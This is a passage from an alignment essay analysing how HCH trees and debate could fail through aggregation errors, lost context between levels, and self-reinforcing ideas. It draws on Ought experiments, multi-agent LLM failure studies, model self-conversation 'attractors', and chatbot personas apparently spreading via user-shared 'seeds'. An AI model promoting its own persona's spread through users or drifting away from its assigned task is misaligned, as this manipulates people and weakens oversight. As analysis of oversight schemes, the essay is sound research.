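The same thing can happen in HCH without any debaters. Hugh asks whether the number is prime, and a helper proposes checking the ranges. Each copy gets a range too large to search fully, tries some of the numbers, finds no divisor, and honestly reports that the range probably contains none. A million copies report the same, and the Hugh above them concludes that the number is prime. An infinite tree could try every number, but a tree of a billion copies could not. Hugh can avoid the problem in the arithmetic case by using the quick test himself, but a long argument about which charity does the most good may have no such test.

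In this kind of failure, unlike the attacks that meta-execution guards against, every copy is still cooperating. Each one read a small, safe question and answered it honestly, and the mistake appeared only when someone put the answers together.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial solution for debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a human can judge. In the example, Bob can give each range a tiny chance of containing a divisor. Alice can't easily prove him wrong unless she knows where the divisor is, and his small doubts about a million ranges can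 add up to serious doubt about her conclusion.

They proved that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The main assumption is that a true claim has a *stable* argument, meaning its conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. Alice's argument about the ranges would be unstable even if the number were prime, so she would have to find a better proof. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. The result also assumes that both debaters play well and that humans judge the smallest claims correctly, but Hugh's copies might share errors that lead them to misjudge those claims.

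Plain HCH has no Alice to challenge the estimates, so the proof doesn't apply. Hugh can still use the idea by asking his helpers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If a very small change in all the probabilities would reverse his conclusion, he should look for another argument before he invests the $100,000.

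## Purposes and context lost between levels

A tree can also go wrong on an easy question, even without an attacker or a hidden flaw in anyone's argument. Hugh's copies form an organisation, with one boss, a billion junior staff and eight layers of managers in between. Everyone wants to help the Hugh at the top, but most have never seen his question. They have to work out what he needs from a message whose writer may not have seen it either.

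### One request and its answer

Suppose the Hugh on level 1 wants to know whether to spend $100,000 on malaria nets or schooling. He asks level 2 how many deaths $100,000 of nets would prevent in a certain district. A rough figure is enough, since he only needs to know which option is better.

The level 2 copy learns from one helper that mosquitoes in the district have become resistant to the usual insecticide, and that only a newer, more expensive kind of net still kills them. He then asks another helper, "What do treated malaria nets cost, delivered to households?" He means the newer kind, but he has been thinking about them all morning and doesn't notice that he hasn't said so.

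The level 3 copy splits this into the price of a net and the cost of transport, and asks level 4, "What is the lowest price per net for a large order of treated nets?" The level 4 copy spends the day going through price lists and finds ordinary treated nets for $2. He has answered the question as written, but anyone who acts on his answer will buy nets that do little good.

By this point nobody knows that the figure is for a comparison with schools, or that the top Hugh would have been happy with a price to the nearest dollar. The level 4 copy spent his afternoon trying to save another ten cents. He still has all of Hugh's common sense, so he ignored nets without insecticide, but he couldn't account for the mosquitoes in a district that nobody had mentioned to him.

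He reports "$2, for ordinary treated nets, from a single price list that is two years old". The level 3 copy adds $2 for transport and writes "$4, though the price may be out of date". He leaves out "ordinary" because he doesn't know it matters. The level 2 copy works out that the money buys 25,000 nets, assumes that every 1,000 nets prevent one death, and writes "about 25 deaths". The Hugh at the top reads a number with no caveats and chooses nets.

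If the newer nets cost $5 delivered, he could have prevented 20 deaths. If the ordinary ones work only a quarter as well in that district, he will prevent about six. (All these figures are invented.) The word "ordinary" would have alerted the level 2 copy, but the answer passed through someone who didn't know what it was for and left the word out. So when copies pass a question down without its purpose, they are likely to leave out the caveats that depend on that purpose when they pass the answer back up.

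Teams of language models make similar mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This is only one case, but in it the wording became stronger from one agent to the next without stronger evidence to support it.

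### Car doors and chocolate

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this kind of failure in his 2007 essay *Lost Purposes*. To get chocolate, you may have to drive to the supermarket, and to do that you have to open the car door. If the supermarket has no chocolate, you don't keep opening the car door, because you remember why you opened it. But a large organisation may pay someone for each door opened, because that is easy to measure, and this person needn't care whether anyone gets chocolate. Yudkowsky argues that each link between an action and its consequence loses some information and some incentive.

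Copies of Hugh keep the incentive. A Hugh whose job is to open car doors would care about the chocolate if anyone told him about it, but he lacks that information. Yudkowsky's example of a sword fight shows why this matters. Someone who learned to parry from a teacher, without understanding the reason for each move, may not see when the usual parry won't work. Similarly, the level 4 copy couldn't see that the cheapest net was the wrong one in this case.

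Yudkowsky rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. This observation doesn't carry over to HCH, even though the planner and the helper are both Hugh. The helper starts from the recording, and the planner made his plan afterwards, so the helper has no more memory of it than a stranger would. The helper still has every skill he started with and is missing only facts, whereas meta-execution might lose a skill such as Hugh's French.

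### What survives nine handovers

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled this kind of loss in firms, under the name of control loss. If each level carries out a fraction *α* of what the level above intended, the share of the original intention that survives *n* handovers is

*α*ⁿ

A ten-level tree has nine handovers between top and bottom. If each handover preserves 90% of the intention, about 39% reaches the bottom level. At 99% per handover, 91% reaches it, and at 50%, almost none does. If answers lose as much on the way up as questions do on the way down, 90% per handover leaves about 15% after the round trip.

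A misdirected answer still goes back to somebody who is waiting for it, which is how the price of the wrong net ended up in the final estimate. If the misdirected 61% of the work were merely useless, Hugh could ignore it. Control loss would then only make the tree less efficient, and the remaining 39% of a billion people's work would still be a great deal.

The model may overestimate how much intention is lost between copies. An employee has to guess what the boss meant, whereas Hugh can ask himself what he would have meant by the same words. That should restore anything every Hugh knows, and it fits Christiano's hope that corrigible helpers will shrink small misunderstandings. It can't restore what one Hugh learned this morning. A "fraction of the intention" is also hard to measure, since the level 2 copy left out only a word or two and lost most of the value of the nets.

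### What good intentions fix

Replacing a bureaucracy's staff with copies of Hugh would remove many of its faults. The copies have no rival departments to defend, no promotions to win, and little reason to hide embarrassing mistakes. In Yudkowsky's essay, a Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. Hugh wouldn't do that, because he has no quota and wants the shoes to keep customers' feet warm.

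He would still have limited time to read. Nobody in the tree could easily tell which of a billion answers deserved credit or blame for the result, and some problems might not split into pieces that one person can handle in a day.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks these remaining difficulties are enough to make HCH hopeless, and compares it to an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote this in a deliberately uncharitable rant and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. Most real bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, so in his view a lack of good intentions can't be the problem. Organisations are short of people who can coordinate the work, and they lack clear boundaries between one person's job and the next.

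One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both want the contract to be good. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to make such partnerships work well. Wentworth still expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would write a much better contract than the two of them together.

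An engineer who replied to him had seen the same thing on ten-person design teams. The team members had to keep explaining their work to each other until they all understood much of the project, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. The engineer was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project. In an HCH tree, the Hugh working on the laser problem might never learn that the project includes an algorithm.

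Wentworth's argument could hold even if most problems can be split up. Solving alignment this way requires splitting every part of it, and then the parts of those parts, so one part that is hard to split might be enough to prevent a solution. Production lines split some work very well, but that doesn't answer his argument.

### Free labour and credit

Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident. Nearly all economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models. An ideal tree also has free labour, so it can do far more explaining and checking than a company could. Wei Dai asked why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

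Wentworth pointed to the difficulty of assigning credit. Economists usually treat credit assignment as an incentive problem, but people also need to know which actions helped and what each resource is worth. Prices provide some of that information, which is useful even to people who agree about everything.

Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, yet they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a unit of infection risk, which ended most of the negotiating. Wei Dai accepted the example but pointed out that detailed work that takes many hours isn't necessarily a problem if labour is free.

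In Ought's version of the tree, each question already comes with a budget of calls, from which a helper can judge how much the question matters. If the level 4 copy had received his question with a tiny budget, he could have guessed that nobody needed the price to the nearest ten cents. But he couldn't have learned from the budget why the question mattered, so he still wouldn't have known about the mosquitoes.

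Wei Dai also asked what human organisations could teach us about credit assignment among copies, since people in organisations always have some reason to claim credit they don't deserve. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where nearly everyone seemed to want the company to succeed, and that these startups still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, without any selfish plan, and that copies would do this too.

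Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, may have made the best argument for copies. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but a designer only has to train Hugh once, before making the recording, and so can use a much more elaborate procedure. Wentworth accepted this point but thought that if it was the reason HCH would beat a company, it should be much more central to the proposals, and people should be testing it on humans now.

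Shah was also impressed by how large a tree could get. If everyone asks two questions, 100 rounds lead to about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, far more than any human organisation has had. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. They disagreed less when they pictured teams of themselves. Shah expected a coalition of Shahs to do much better than one Shah, given time to get used to a procedure. Wentworth thought a group of Wentworths would basically do fine, mainly because the group wouldn't end up using very many Wentworths.

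Extra copies seem to be of limited help wherever one person has to read and decide. The Hugh at the top can have a million copies prepare his briefing, but he must read it himself in a day, and the copies can include only what they know he needs. How serious this problem is depends on how well people can write for a reader, or a helper, who shares none of their context. Ought has tested how well real people do this.

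### Ten minutes each

In autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler in relay. Each player had ten minutes to read the previous players' notes and code, add something useful and hand over to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans (2020), reports that the volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 puzzles they started.

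The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably in part because of one wrong line of code. The mistake stayed in the program until the last player's turn because it was hard to find in ten minutes.

The volunteers produced four solutions in 48 hours, or one every 12 hours, but this rate may make relay look worse than it is. They spent an average of only 72 minutes on each of the 40 puzzles, and 15 of the chains had five players or fewer, so they may have abandoned many puzzles before even a good relay team could have finished them. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

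Wentworth cites this experiment as strong evidence against splitting problems up. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The official account is less negative and includes an example in which the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

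A player who commented on the write-up said that some rounds began with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading the notes could take the full ten minutes. The best rounds began with a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which the player could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The player also said that the relay felt like working with oneself across time, like returning to an old project and finding that you hadn't taken the right notes. If that is right, making all 103 players the same person would help less than one might hope.

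### Judges who see one step

HCH is a tree rather than a chain, and Ought later built software for trees. At first, people split a task into smaller tasks and passed them on, but any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. According to *What we do and why* (2019), Ought therefore switched to splitting up the work of checking answers. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question became a new problem of the same kind for another judge.

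These trees also became unmanageable. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 smaller questions and hadn't reached an answer after more than two months. Ought reported that the method didn't yet work reliably, and that people hadn't developed good strategies for asking questions just by playing the game. That supports Shah's emphasis on working out the procedure in advance.

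Ought (2020) then tried small trees with a fixed shape. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and backed the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the claim counted as true only if every step seemed sound. The main analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% with a layer of smaller claims in between.

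This is modest progress at best. The researchers chose the scoring rules after seeing the results, and with other rules the accuracy of the largest trees fell as low as 55%. They couldn't tell whether the extra layer had helped.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Under one scoring rule, nine false claims got through, eight of them partly because the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

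A missing caveat is one such absence. The judges were strangers who often disagreed, so exact copies might have been more consistent, but they might also have all overlooked the same things.

### Teams without careers

Language-model agents have no careers to protect, so their teams give some idea of how much trouble remains without office politics. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of work by seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Withholding information accounted for only 0.85% of the failures, compared with 7.4% for drifting away from the task and 6.8% for not asking for clarification.

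Those systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old, so their overall failure rates are weak evidence about current teams and even weaker evidence about a tree of careful humans. The small share of failures that involved withholding information is more useful, because it shows that agents can fail often while hiding little from each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly attributes many team failures to unreliable agents, and fewer to agents that pursue their own goals.

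Whether a team helps seems to depend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a company at once, teams with a coordinator scored 63% and single agents 35%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

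To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time, and all the agents could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs were pointless.

These results only partly count against HCH. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same amount of computation, so teams had less left for thinking after exchanging messages. Hugh wouldn't face that trade-off in a tree with unlimited labour, but he would still have to compress what he knows into messages, which the researchers consider an unavoidable drawback of working in a team.

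They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a simple model in which a coordinator catches some of the mistakes before they reach the final result. Hugh does the same when he stops a lapsed copy's answer, but he can catch only what looks like a mistake. Everything the level 4 copy wrote was correct, including the price of $2, so nothing in its answer looked like a mistake.

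That also makes it hard to say who was to blame for the nets. The level 2 copy left out a word that seemed obvious, and the level 3 copy left out one that seemed irrelevant. Nobody lied or was careless in a way a manager would notice. Researchers have the same trouble with language models. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that models judging the cause of a failure may disagree even when they have the same information. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most methods for finding the agent at fault rely on a log of the agents' actions and don't explicitly account for which agents could communicate with which. Wentworth seems to be right that assigning credit is hard even when nobody wants to distort it.

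### Telling the helper why

The obvious remedy is for Hugh to send the reason along with the question. In a ten-level tree with 50-word questions, a copy on the bottom level can read all nine questions above his own in about two minutes. The level 4 copy would then have known that somebody was comparing nets with schools in a certain district and that a rough price was enough.

He still wouldn't have known about the resistant mosquitoes, because that fact came from another helper's reply and was never in a question. The level 2 copy could also pass on everything he has learned, but he can't tell which parts will matter two levels down. If he sends it all, his helpers will be like the relay player with ten pages of notes.

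Teams of language models do better when they are reminded of their purpose. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the work against the overall objective, task success improved by 15.6%, and clearer roles for the agents improved it by 9.4%. But in an experiment discussed under the relay write-up, where people passed on strategies for using a tool, a predecessor's theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that the theory made people stop experimenting too soon.

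A helper could also ask what the question means. In plain HCH he gets only one reply, so he would have to use it to ask "Which kind of net?", and the copy above would have to start again with a new helper. If that copy didn't know either, he would have to ask the copy above him. If even one in a million of the copies at the bottom needed something that only the top Hugh knows, he would face a thousand questions in a day.

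Strong HCH avoids this problem because a thousand helpers with a pointer to the top Hugh can each question a separate version of him. But a helper has to realise he needs to ask, and one given the question "What is the lowest price per net for a large order of treated nets?" would see no sign that anything is missing.

Pointers can also lead to the full record of what everyone above has read. No single copy could read all of it, but he could divide the reading among as many other copies as he needed. Before the level 2 copy uses the $4 figure, he could give a fresh Hugh his own notes and the helpers' original replies, and ask whether they are all about the same kind of net. That Hugh would see "ordinary" on one page and "only the newer kind works" on another. A specific question like this should also work better than a general request to look for problems, since Ought's judges often overlooked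 what was missing.

The check works only if somebody has both pages open at once, which is what meta-execution tries to prevent.

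## Ideas that spread from copy to copy

The word "ordinary" dropped out of the answer about malaria nets because the copy who read the answer saw no reason to repeat that word. Hugh repeats other things, such as stories, much more reliably. If a helper mentions a girl who died a week before the nets reached her village, the Hugh who reads about her may well include her story in his own answer, and so may the Hugh above him. The story spreads because people like Hugh tend to repeat such stories, and it would spread just as well if it were false.

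The same is true of a slogan, a theory, or a habit such as always asking for the cost per death prevented. Christiano lists this among the ways a group of well-meaning copies could go wrong, and warns that the group is "applying selection pressure to patterns and behaviors propagating through the group". He worries most about patterns that end up planning towards goals, but a pattern can spread without planning, as a catchy tune does.

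### Down through questions

An idea moves down the tree when a Hugh puts it into the questions he asks. Suppose a copy on level 3 becomes convinced that insects matter more than people, and lets this show in all ten of his questions. Each reader has a chance *c* of catching the conviction and writing his own ten questions in the same spirit. From one level to the next, the average number of converted copies changes by a factor of

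10 × *c*

If *c* is 5%, the number halves at each level and the idea soon dies out. If *c* is 20%, it doubles, and about 128 copies on the bottom level end up converted. At 50%, about 78,000 do, out of the ten million below him on that level. The idea grows whenever *c* is above 10%, so it can fail with eight readers in ten and still spread. (It also needs some luck at the start. Even with *c* at 20%, it dies out about one time in six.)

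This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *c* for any idea. It would surely vary with the work. For example, a copy who has to divide $100,000 by the price of a net has little reason to think about insects.

Most of what spreads down the tree is probably ordinary assumptions contained in the questions, rather than ideas that convert the copies to a new belief. If the top Hugh asks which programme prevents the most deaths per dollar, nearly every copy below him will assume that deaths are what count, because they want to answer the question he asked, and nobody will bring up other benefits such as schooling. When ten copies reply using that measure, Hugh may feel more confident in it, although he supplied it himself.

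### Up through answers

In plain HCH an answer has only one reader, the copy who asked for it. An idea in an answer therefore has no chance to multiply on the way up, and has to get past one reader after another. If each reader adopts it and repeats it with probability *u*, an idea that starts with one copy on the bottom level reaches the final recommendation with probability

*u*⁹

An idea that starts with any one copy at the bottom has a 0.2% chance of reaching the top if half its readers repeat it (*u* = 0.5), and a 91% chance if 99% of them do (*u* = 0.99). In ordinary life, an idea that half its readers repeat would count as very catchy.

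But the bottom level has a billion copies, and the same idea may occur to many of them. Suppose it occurs to one in a million, and that a Hugh who sees it in several answers has a separate chance of adopting it from each. With *u* at 0.5, the idea reaches the final recommendation about 80% of the time. So moderately catchy ideas that any Hugh might think of may be more likely to get through than brilliant ones that occur to a single copy.

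Selection happens when Hugh has to choose between answers, because he keeps the one he finds most convincing. Suppose one in a thousand bottom-level answers includes the story of the girl, and the story makes an answer twice as likely to win as each of its rivals. If every Hugh keeps one answer out of ten and builds his own on it, the share with the story grows at each level, and after nine rounds the top Hugh's answer includes it about 18% of the time. Without this advantage, the figure would stay at 0.1%. The increase comes from each copy's mild preference compounding over the rounds, even though no copy was looking for moving stories.

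Sound proofs also spread by convincing people, and the tree depends on that. As in the contest between drafts, the danger comes from questions whose answers Hugh can't check, such as what "social good" means.

### Extra routes in strong HCH

An idea can reach many more copies in strong HCH, because any number of them can receive a pointer to the same page. If a thousand copies open each page, the idea spreads to more and more pages whenever more than one in a thousand of them write it into a new page. Pointers also let an idea pass directly from one branch to another, whereas in plain HCH it must first reach a Hugh above both branches, who then includes it in a later question.

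True ideas can spread this way too. One copy who learned that the mosquitoes are resistant to the usual insecticide could tell everyone who was pricing nets, which would have prevented the mistake with the ordinary nets. Corrections are at a disadvantage, though, because old pages are permanent in the strict version of strong HCH, so copies with an old pointer will go on reading the error. If anyone could edit the shared memory, Hugh could delete the error, but a copy who sincerely believed it could also delete his correction.

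Long dialogues and stored notes can also involve far more than nine handovers. Even an idea with a *u* of 0.99 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a thousand handovers if nothing restores it. An idea that lasts that long must therefore be one that copies return to after abandoning it.

### Ideas that repair themselves

Such a pattern is an attractor, a set of messages that copies tend to answer with more messages from the same set. Very sad text might be one, if reading it leads a Hugh to write more of it. Careful reasoning might be another, if reading a well-argued note inclines a Hugh to argue well. Silence is also an attractor if a Hugh does nothing unless asked.

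To last, an attractor has to survive small errors, so a brainwashing signal is unlikely to last. Suppose a pattern of flashing lights compelled anyone who saw it to reproduce it exactly. The first viewer to get one flash wrong would end the chain, because the next viewer would see only meaningless lights. A sad mood is much more robust. If one Hugh writes a slightly more cheerful page than the last, the page is still sad, and the next reader drifts back towards gloom. The attractors that last should therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature.

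A way of framing the problem could spread this way, since a Hugh who reads about deaths per dollar starts thinking in those terms. An apparent solution to the whole problem could also spread, because every Hugh who read it would feel he had to pass it on at once. Some attractors, such as a joke too good not to share or a seductive conspiracy theory, might draw in even people who had resolved to stick to the question.

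Few of these would do much harm in a single message. But they could last because of human psychology rather than because they help to answer anything, and a long enough series of messages could then fill up with them. They may also put Hugh in unusual frames of mind in which nobody has tested his judgement. Careful reasoning may not be a single attractor that a designer could aim for, since good reasoning about the price of nets looks very different from good reasoning about the moral standing of insects.

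Hugh is most vulnerable to ideas that spread from copy to copy when he tries hardest to be open-minded. Suppose he suspects that his idea of social good is too narrow, and asks his copies for whatever would most change his mind. He hopes to hear the truth, but he gets the ideas that copies were most likely to pass up the tree. If he started in an unproductive frame of mind, so did every copy, and whether the tree gets out of it may depend on luck.

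One reply is that human research has the same problem. People have passed ideas to each other for centuries, and if that leads to bad attractors, then human attempts to work out what is good, or how to make AI safe, are equally at risk. This is a fair challenge, but the tree seems more vulnerable. All its members are the same person, so an idea that appeals to one will appeal to the rest, whereas a human community usually contains someone who dislikes the popular theory. A copy can also put far less into a message than a person carries over from one day to the next. A defender can fill the tree with different people and let them write at length, but the result is less like HCH and more like an ordinary research community.

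### Answers that support themselves

The definition of HCH allows an even stranger kind of attractor. A table could list a reply to every possible question. If Hugh answered each question while consulting this table in place of his machine, his answers would form a second table. The definition requires only that the two tables be identical, and more than one table may meet this requirement.

If Hugh responds to "Does God exist?" by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, a table passes the test whether its entry for that question is "yes" or "no". In the discussion under the original definition of HCH, cousin_it raised the possibility of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A table with this message in every entry would pass the test if Hugh always consults the machine before he replies. Each copy would send the message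 because he had just read it, even though no copy had ever come up with it.

A scene in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel works the same way. Harry plans to factor 181,429 with a time machine. He will receive a note from his future self, try the two numbers on it, and send back the next pair if they are wrong, so that only a note with the right factors should be consistent. But the note he receives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", and it frightens him so much that he copies it out and sends it back, which makes that note consistent too.

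Christiano told cousin_it that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer" if one of the possible solutions is bad, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad one.

A finite tree rules out answers that no copy originated. The copies on the bottom level consult nobody, so the recording and the question determine what each of them writes. Their answers determine what the copies on level 9 write, and so on to the top, so only one result is possible. Kennaway's rule that every question must be smaller than the one before works for the same reason. A universal answer can still take over a finite tree, but only if some copy writes it first. One copy in a billion would be enough if every copy that read the answer repeated it.

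A finite tree's single result may also depend on the number of levels. Suppose that on some question Hugh always says the opposite of what the machine tells him. If the tree's answer is "yes" with nine levels, it is "no" with ten. An endless tree has no consistent answer in this case.

### Chains of people

Psychologists have studied the spread of ideas with chains in which each person learns from what the previous person produced. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed such chains mathematically, assuming that each learner starts with the same expectations, updates them correctly on the evidence, and then picks a belief at random in proportion to how probable it seems. In the long run, the beliefs in such a chain reflect the learners' starting expectations, whatever the first learner knew.

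An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose Hugh starts out 80% sure that nets do more good than schooling, but schooling is better and the first copy knows it. He sends the next copy a single piece of evidence, which has a 90% chance of supporting his view. That copy updates on it, settles on a view, and sends a piece of evidence of his own. After one handover, the chance that the current copy favours nets is 37%. After nine, it is almost exactly 80%, the same as if the first copy had not known the truth.

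Kalish, Griffiths and a colleague tested the idea on people in the same year. Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another, and their guesses became the examples for the next person. The chains tended to drift towards a simple rising line, even when the first person had seen a quite different pattern.

This kind of drift happens only when copies pass on a sample of what they believe and discard what they were told. A Hugh who forwards the original evidence with his conclusion loses much less, as does one who looks up new facts at every level. The result is more worrying for questions that no fact settles, because each copy then relies mostly on his starting expectations.

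### Telephone games with language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran similar chains with language models. One copy of a model reworked a human-written text and passed the result to a fresh copy, and so on for 50 steps. Depending on the chain, each copy was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Six models, three tasks, 20 starting texts and five repeats of each combination made 1,800 chains. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step.

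To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

end = *I* + *s* × start

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, *I*/(1 − *s*), whatever the starting value. The paper calls 1 − *s* the strength of the attractor. For example, if *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4, text lengths approach 500 characters. A text that starts at 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after the first chain and 580 after the second. Every combination of model, task and property had such a fixed value.

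That finding is weaker evidence of attraction than it sounds, because a chain whose text drifted at random until it no longer depended on the starting text would also have an *s* near zero, and so would count as strongly attracted. The spread of the results is better evidence. Toxicity quickly narrowed to a peak near zero in all conditions, whereas positivity kept much of its original spread when the task was to rephrase.

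The comparison between tasks is the most directly relevant to HCH. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Hugh has about as little freedom in answering a question about the delivered price of a net as a model has in rephrasing a text, but he has a great deal in answering one about the meaning of social good.

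A single step was also a poor guide to a long chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. A ten-level tree has nine handovers, so a designer who tested each candidate for Hugh on one message could choose the wrong person. All six models are old, and the two with the weakest attraction, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, were among the more capable, so newer models might preserve a text better.

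### Models in conversation with themselves

Two instances of one language model are more like two copies of Hugh than any two people are. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests done before the model's release, describes conversations between two instances that were told little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says that nobody trained the model for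 it.

When the model had a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached this state less often, but still did so within 50 turns in about 13% of tests. The length of the conversation also mattered. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not started exchanging emoji or fallen silent.

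One explanation is that each instance replies with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed. If each message were 5% more enthusiastic than the last (an invented figure), enthusiasm would grow by about half over nine messages and more than fourfold over 30. If this explanation is right, a plain ten-level tree would end well before reaching the bliss, but a long dialogue in strong HCH could continue until it did.

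For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of them, and no model from the 4.5 generation onward reached it. The later models had different attractors instead. Opus 4.6 finished 57% of its conversations by trading single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two instances couldn't stop talking. Mythos Preview's attractor is harder to spot because every message in it makes sense.

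The old attractor may not have disappeared entirely, either. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that several models still converge on spiritual bliss when they talk to themselves for 60 messages. The two results may differ partly because the researchers defined "bliss" differently. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave models safety tests after these conversations. Dialogue made the models' responses safer, and those that had reached bliss gave the most aligned responses. An attractor can evidently leave an agent well-behaved, but a Hugh in a state of spiritual bliss would be little help with the $100,000.

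In all these conversations the models had no particular task. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied pairs of models that debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against. The researchers computed a numerical summary of each message's text. When a model debated itself, the summaries of its final messages fell into a region separate from those of other models, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates. The summaries reflect style as well as content, so part of the result may be each model's manner of speaking.

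In the same study, models that talked to themselves without assigned sides settled at steady levels of support for a claim and didn't keep getting more extreme. This is some reassuring evidence that talking to a copy doesn't always amplify what the two have in common.

### Personas that spread through their users

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post, describes ideas that seem to have spread among AI systems in public use. It covers hundreds and perhaps thousands of user accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas had strikingly similar interests, above all spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many users posted on their persona's behalf. They shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer records that would let one particular persona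 return. The post reports that when a few seeds were tried on a newer model, about half produced a persona of this kind.

This evidence is observational. The author went looking for such accounts, had no comparison group, and couldn't say what share of users were affected or what caused the pattern. A persona that never encouraged anyone to post about it would hardly ever turn up in a search of Reddit, so the sample would make personas seem to promote their own spread even if most did not. The author also guesses, from the shared themes, that spiritual bliss is the same phenomenon.

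The mechanism is still plausible, and it needs little more than a place to keep text. A chatbot forgets its persona when a new conversation starts, but the user keeps the text that produced it and can paste it in again. Hugh's copies also forget everything, but strong HCH gives them such a place.

### What might stop an idea from spreading

Christiano thinks reliability and security amplification can probably deal with patterns that spread, because both can be applied to groups of copies as well as single copies. He also says he finds the problem complicated and confusing and lacks the tools to analyse it. Several simpler defences follow from the way ideas spread.

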